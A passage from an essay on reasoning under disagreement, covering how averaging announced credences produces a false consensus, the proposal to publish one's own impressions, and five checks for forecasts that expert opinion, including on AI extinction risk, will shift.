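The mistake persists as more people join. Suppose seven others arrive one at a time. Each looks at the tree, has an impression of 0.4, as Beatrice and Charlie did, and averages it with every figure announced so far. The fourth person gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 4, which is 0.6 again, and so does everyone after. Nine of the ten people end up saying that the tree is probably an oak, although they privately think it probably isn't. The average of all ten impressions is 0.44.

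Lewis's remedy is that people should usually publish their credence by their own lights and keep their all-things-considered credence mostly for private use. Others can then combine the published credences with their own without counting anybody twice. Beatrice would announce 0.4 and bet at 0.6. Someone who also has a forecast of what experts will think in ten years should report it as a third figure, since listeners who mistake it for his own impression will count the experts' opinions again.

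The remedy depends on people knowing what they would have thought alone. If Adam talked about the shape of the leaves before anyone else had looked up, the impressions the others take to be their own may already be partly his.

### Why misuse does not refute the argument

In 1825 a geologist who agreed with James Hutton that the earth was immensely old could have predicted, in much the same words as Penn, that his colleagues were coming round to his view, and he would have been right. The creationists' forecasts failed because they were wrong about the evidence and about biologists. They did not fail because of a flaw in the theorem that a rational person's credence has no expected change, or in the idea of deferring to people who will know more.

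If the people who use an argument have a poor record, each of them still has reason to be careful. Lewis compares the best contrarians he knows of to venture capitalists, because their bold guesses come true more often than chance would predict but less than half the time. He credits the philosopher Will MacAskill with the point that many contrarians with good records may have been lucky. If 1,000 people each make three independent predictions with a 20% chance of coming true, about eight will get all three right.

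### Five checks

A dissenter can test a forecast of expert opinion before relying on it. For example, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 is now 5%, and an outsider might expect it to rise.

1. **A date.** "The experts will come round" can never fail. "The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert will say at least 10% by the end of 2031" can.
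2. **A full distribution.** He gave a 70% chance of a rise to 10%, a 20% chance of no change and a 10% chance of a fall to 2%. His own estimate should depend on the average of these, not on the likeliest of them.
3. **A named cause.** He should say what will move the experts, and whether it would move them just as far if the claim were false. If it would, as with fashion or political pressure, he should leave his credence where it is.
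4. **What would count against the forecast.** He might decide now that if the median is down to 3% in 2029, he will halve the chance he gives to the rise. If he can think of no result that would lower it, he has the worrier's filter.
5. **A record of past forecasts.** Suppose he has made 20 dated predictions of this kind, each with 70% confidence, and eight came true. He should then treat his 70% as 40%. If he moves the other 30 points to "no change" and still thinks that evidence will drive 90% of any movement, his credence falls from 7.9% to 6.5%.
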